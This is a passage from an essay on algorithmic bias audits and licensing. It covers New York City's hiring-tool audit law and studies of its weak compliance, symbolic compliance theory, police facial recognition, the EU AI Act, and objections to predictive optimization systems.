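In the job applicant example, the women's ratio is 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, though this "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor calculates the ratio from the share of each group that scores above the median.

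The ratio compares outcomes and doesn't measure errors. Nobody has to check whether the people the tool selected were good at the job, so a tool that scored applicants at random would do very well. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found that some auditors with too little real data used invented applicants, which the rules allow, and that some of these auditors produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. An audit based on random scores can't show how the tool treats real people.

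The law "does not require any specific actions based on the results" of an audit, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces it. DCWP's complaints page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, invites reports of a missing audit, a missing summary or a missing notice to candidates. An employer whose tool selected women at half the rate of men could comply with this law by publishing that fact. Other laws against discrimination would still apply, but somebody would have to bring a case under them.

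Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules largely let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The city doesn't keep a list of approved auditors. An auditor must not have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but the employer chooses and hires the auditor.

### What the published audits left out

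Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding every audit they could, and had collected 116 by November 2024. In 83 per cent of them, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and in several the auditor lacked this information for more people than it had it for. The effect can be large. If s people out of n in a group were selected, and x more applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere in this range:

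s ÷ (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

Suppose that the tool selected 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, and that another 50 applicants did not give their sex. The published impact ratio would be 0.8 regardless of the sex of those 50 or whether the tool selected them. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's actual selection rate was 27 per cent and their impact ratio was 0.53. If all 50 were women whom it selected, the women's rate was 60 per cent, which is higher than the men's.

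Under extreme assumptions like these, 70 per cent of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues examined could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the figure was 28 per cent. Even in the published numbers, 53 per cent of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8.

Several companies nevertheless presented their audits as certificates. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. Another audit used only invented data and showed every result in green. A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". News reports had encouraged this reading when the law took effect by telling the public that companies would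 have to prove their software was not sexist or racist.

### How many employers complied

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students looked for audits as a job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted the notice that tells candidates about the tool. Employers that posted neither may still be complying, because employers themselves decide whether the law covers them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule human decisions. Two companies could therefore use identical software, and only the one that relied on it more would need an audit.

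An employer without a posted audit might therefore be breaking the law, or might not use such a tool. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits they found were below 0.8. (This is more consistent with the 53 per cent above than it seems, because one low ratio puts a whole audit in that group.) The tools may have been that good, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. A lawyer might advise this, because anyone suing for discrimination could use a published ratio of 0.6 as evidence. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day, and a lawsuit could cost much more.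 The published results are therefore probably better than audit results overall.

Enforcement did not correct this. New York State's comptroller audited the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), three quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the department. City staff had found one problem in what 32 companies had published, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same material. The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

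Stricter enforcement would produce more audits, and more honest ones, but employers could still use a tool with a terrible result because the law doesn't prohibit it. New York required an audit before use, as a licensing system might, but gave no one the power to refuse to allow a tool.

### Why an empty audit can still reassure people

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described a similar pattern. He argued that auditors often check an organisation's systems of control instead of the work itself, and that organisations rearrange themselves to be easy to audit. The audit becomes a ritual that reassures outsiders whether or not the work has improved. An audit of random scores for invented applicants fits this description well.

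The sociologist Lauren Edelman explained how such rituals can acquire legal force. American civil rights laws forbid discrimination without spelling out what employers must do, so companies created equal opportunity policies, complaint procedures and diversity offices. *Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) argues that judges came to treat these structures as evidence that a company had obeyed the law, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman called this symbolic compliance. If courts treated bias audits the same way, an employer could answer a discrimination claim by producing the audit.

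The record on police cameras is mixed. In the Bridges case, the Court of Appeal did not accept South Wales Police's paperwork as sufficient, contrary to what Edelman's theory would predict. But Thompson and Carlo brought no equality claim against the Metropolitan Police, perhaps because of the 2023 laboratory test. That test was too substantive to count as symbolic compliance, but the case suggests that a competent audit can discourage a challenge even when the software's later false alerts are as uneven as London's.

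Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, warn that audits organised by the company under scrutiny may give false assurance or rule out remedies such as abolishing the system. They examined 390 auditing tools and interviewed 35 people who carry out audits, and found plenty of tools for measuring a system but far fewer for discovering harms or pressing for change afterwards. According to Biometric Update's *AI skeptics to lawmakers*, a 2021 report by European Digital Rights, an alliance of campaign groups, argues that removing bias from algorithms leaves technology companies in charge, and that the work usually falls to the same people who built the biased system.

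### The case for audits

Defenders of audits can accept much of this and still think that laws should require audits. They argue that audits find real faults, publicity forces companies to improve, the results give courts something to enforce, and some audits lead to a system being shut down.

Audits do find faults, such as the errors on darker-skinned women in *Gender Shades* and the gap in Essex Police's cameras. Outsiders can sometimes find faults even when officials won't share an algorithm. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers worked with home care nurses to fill in assessments for 1,200 patients and estimate how a proposed algorithm would affect people's care. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) describes this case among 40 campaigns against algorithms in various countries.

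There is also good evidence that publicity leads to improvement, at least on the task the auditors tested. In New York, the threat of an audit changed behaviour even where nobody enforced the law. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers avoided AI hiring tools altogether, and one company told Wright and colleagues that it used them elsewhere but not for jobs in the city. This counts against the idea that audits mainly help spread a technology. An employer that expects a bad result, or fears the cost of getting a good one, may decide the tool isn't worth having. Whether applicants benefited depends on how fairly people then read their applications, which no law required anyone to measure.

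The argument about courts is weaker. Johnson and colleagues found that campaigns resolved by courts or regulators took years. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho spent more than 2,000 hours and $40,000 on experts to reach a settlement over an algorithm that had cut their clients' care. The rulings also tended to rest on grounds other than bias. Courts in Idaho and Arkansas relied on due process and administrative law, and a Dutch court stopped a benefit fraud algorithm because it violated the right to privacy. Evidence about how an algorithm behaves can help in such cases, but equal error rates would have been a weak defence.

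Audits can help to end the use of a system. Of the 40 algorithms, 24 had been abandoned by at least one user by the time of the study, mostly by the organisation's own choice. Johnson and colleagues call large audits "highly effective" and note that many organisations cited *Gender Shades* when they suspended the sale or use of facial recognition. But they chose cases that already had a campaign and good public records, so the 24 are weak evidence of how often audits succeed in general. In a much broader review of 341 academic audit studies and work by journalists, regulators and others, Birhane and colleagues found that only some audits led to real consequences.

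All this is a strong case for requiring audits and publishing the results, but most of that case depends on audits that find serious faults. When an audit goes well, the defender can say only that the auditors found no serious fault in what they tested.

### What a licence would test besides bias

In *Defanging facial recognition*, a McGill University thesis, Stephanie Cairns (2021) imagines that Canada has suspended government use of facial recognition and works out what would have to change before the suspension could safely end. Low bias is one requirement, and Cairns helped develop a method for achieving it. Cairns also calls for rules on collecting and keeping facial data and for limits on use, and leaves open whether some uses would be too dangerous "even if the problem of bias is solved".

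A licence could put this into practice, starting with a stated purpose. "Finding people wanted for violent offences" can be checked against the watchlist, while "preventing crime" would cover almost anything. The purpose also determines which errors matter most. Cairns would give priority to equal false positives where an error could lead to arrest, and to equal misses where errors would keep locking people out of an office.

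The agency would then have to show that it needs the system for that purpose. Sweden's data protection authority fined a school for using facial recognition to record attendance, partly because the method was out of proportion to the problem. A teacher can record attendance by calling a register, so better accuracy for every group of pupils would not have made facial recognition necessary.

Whether a system helps has to be tested in live use, by comparing the results with what would have happened without it. The British Transport Police's trial had a very low error rate, but facial recognition led to no arrests. Smart Check performed well on old applications but no better than caseworkers on new ones. A police force could use facial recognition cameras on randomly chosen days, as the Los Angeles police did with PredPol's maps, and compare arrests and reported crime with those on other days.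 Such a trial would itself need permission, but only for limited, temporary use.

The licence would also have to account for exposure. The force could report how often it scans each group, how many people it stops and what happens to them. The public cannot currently judge whether unequal exposure is justified, because nobody publishes these numbers.

A cap on scale needs careful wording. If a regulator limited the number of false positives, better software would automatically loosen the limit:

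permitted scans = permitted false positives ÷ false positive rate

At the early British trials' rate of 1 false positive in 1,000 scans, a limit of ten false positives a year would have allowed 10,000 scans. At the Metropolitan Police's 2024–25 rate, it would have allowed about 3.15 million, the number of faces the force scanned that year. A cap meant to restrain use harm therefore has to limit the number of scans, or the hours and places where they happen. Police could still catch more wanted people with a better product if the force can apply for a higher cap and show that the extra scans would do enough good. This would answer supporters of the cameras who object that a cap prevents those extra catches.

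New uses would need fresh approval. A camera licensed for finding murder suspects should not be used to find people with unpaid fines just because somebody has added their names to a list. Massachusetts adopted a modest version of this after its governor blocked stricter rules. Local police there need a judge's permission before they request a search of the state police, FBI or driving licence databases. Cairns sees such requirements as a way to reduce how often officials use a technology, which an accuracy test cannot do.

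Finally, somebody outside the agency must be able to withdraw the licence, for reasons set out in advance. The licence should apply to a particular version and threshold, so that police chiefs cannot undo a bias fix after a month, as they did in Britain. The watchdog that the British government plans would be an obvious choice to hold this power, if Parliament grants it. Withdrawal should also cover past decisions. Johnson and colleagues found that organisations that gave up an algorithm already in use usually did not reopen its decisions. British exam boards were an exception. They replaced the grades that an algorithm had assigned with grades based on teachers' assessments.

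### Objections to licensing

These requirements would be expensive, and they would delay some useful systems and prevent others. A hospital that wants to offer extra care to the sickest patients shouldn't face the same requirements as a police force that wants to scan a city. The requirements should depend on what happens to the people the system correctly selects, and on whether they can decline.

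No one licenses the human alternative either. A police officer can stop a man who vaguely resembles a suspect without first proving that officers recognise all races equally well. Defenders of the software can reasonably call this a double standard. A partial answer is that a force can apply one product, with one flaw, to millions of people, whereas a single officer meets far fewer. A good licensing body would still compare the system with the people who would otherwise do the job.

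Critics of surveillance have the opposite worry, that a demanding licence would legitimise the cameras more than any audit. If a regulator had approved the purpose, the benefit and the number of scans, campaigners would find it much harder to argue that the cameras should not be there. They are right, and those who think no level of scanning is acceptable should oppose licensing. Everyone else has a reason to want the regulator to ask the right questions. Cairns adds one that regulators find hard to measure, which is whether surveillance makes people censor themselves. Within about 40 years, Canada went from prosecuting men for having sex with men to largely accepting same-sex marriage, and some scholars argue that this kind of change depends on people being able to meet unobserved.

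### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union comes closer to licensing than New York does, although its rules vary greatly between uses. The AI Act of 2024 classes many systems as high-risk, including those that screen job applicants, assess claims for public benefits or identify people at a distance. Their suppliers must manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep records, make human oversight possible and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. For hiring and benefits, the supplier checks its own compliance, though regulators can investigate and force a dangerous product off the market.

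Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems. They have to describe what they will use the system for, how long and how often they will use it, and who might be harmed. The assessment goes well beyond bias and covers several of the matters that a licence would. But the public body only has to notify the regulator of its assessment, not get approval, and the Act doesn't require it to prove a benefit in live use or accept a cap.

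The Act is much stricter about live facial recognition by police. It bans the practice in public places except to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious offences. A country that wants to allow these exceptions must first pass its own law. Police then need a judge or an independent authority to approve each use and to limit the time, the place and the people they are looking for. In an emergency they can begin at once, but they must apply for approval within 24 hours, and if they are refused they must stop and delete the data.

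The European rules are a licence in nearly every respect. London's practice would be hard to fit within them. The Metropolitan Police compare passers-by with a list of more than 18,000 names, and the most common offence among those arrested in a year was theft, which is not on the European list of offences. Eliminating errors would not change that. The European rules still have gaps, because a camera that looks for one abducted child scans everyone who walks past, and a judge who approves every request would not restrain anyone. Police also face looser rules when they search stored images.

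The strict rules on live recognition have applied since February 2025. The Act as passed applied most duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 and gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for uses such as hiring and policing, to December 2027 at the latest, because the technical standards were not ready. On either timetable, Europe restricted the most intrusive use of facial recognition well before it required suppliers to examine their data for bias.

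### Uses that no audit can rescue

Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023) that, for one large class of systems, a good audit result should not be reason enough even to consider deployment. These systems learn from past records to predict what a person will do, then base a decision about that person on the prediction. Examples include COMPAS and the Allegheny child welfare tool. The class excludes face matching, because whether two pictures show the same person is a fact about the present.

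Wang and colleagues raise seven objections to such systems, and unequal performance between groups is only one of them. An accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision. If a court's tool correctly predicts that a defendant will miss a hearing, the best response might be a text message or bus fare, but the judge cannot learn that from the tool. The records often measure the wrong thing, as when arrests stand in for crime. The population changes after training, people adapt to the scoring, and many events in a person's life are hard to predict. People also cannot easily contest a forecast, since nobody can prove what they would have done. Wang and colleagues argue that these problems recur so often that developers should have to show why their system avoids them before anyone treats it as legitimate.

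Judges and caseworkers also make predictions, and most of the objections to predictive software apply to their predictions too. In the New York simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, an algorithm could have jailed far fewer people than judges did without more missed court dates. A blanket presumption against predictive software might protect a worse practice just because it is older. But when Kentucky's judges were given risk scores, they released only slightly more people. Illinois ended cash bail without requiring a score in its place, though judges there may consult one. An agency that compares software only with current practice may miss the option of changing the rules, as Illinois did.

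A licensing body should therefore ask whether the decision ought to depend on a prediction about the individual before it asks anyone to measure the error gap. Good bias audits are expensive, and an agency that has already paid for one, and for the fix that followed, will find it harder to accept that it should have sent people a text message instead of making predictions about them.
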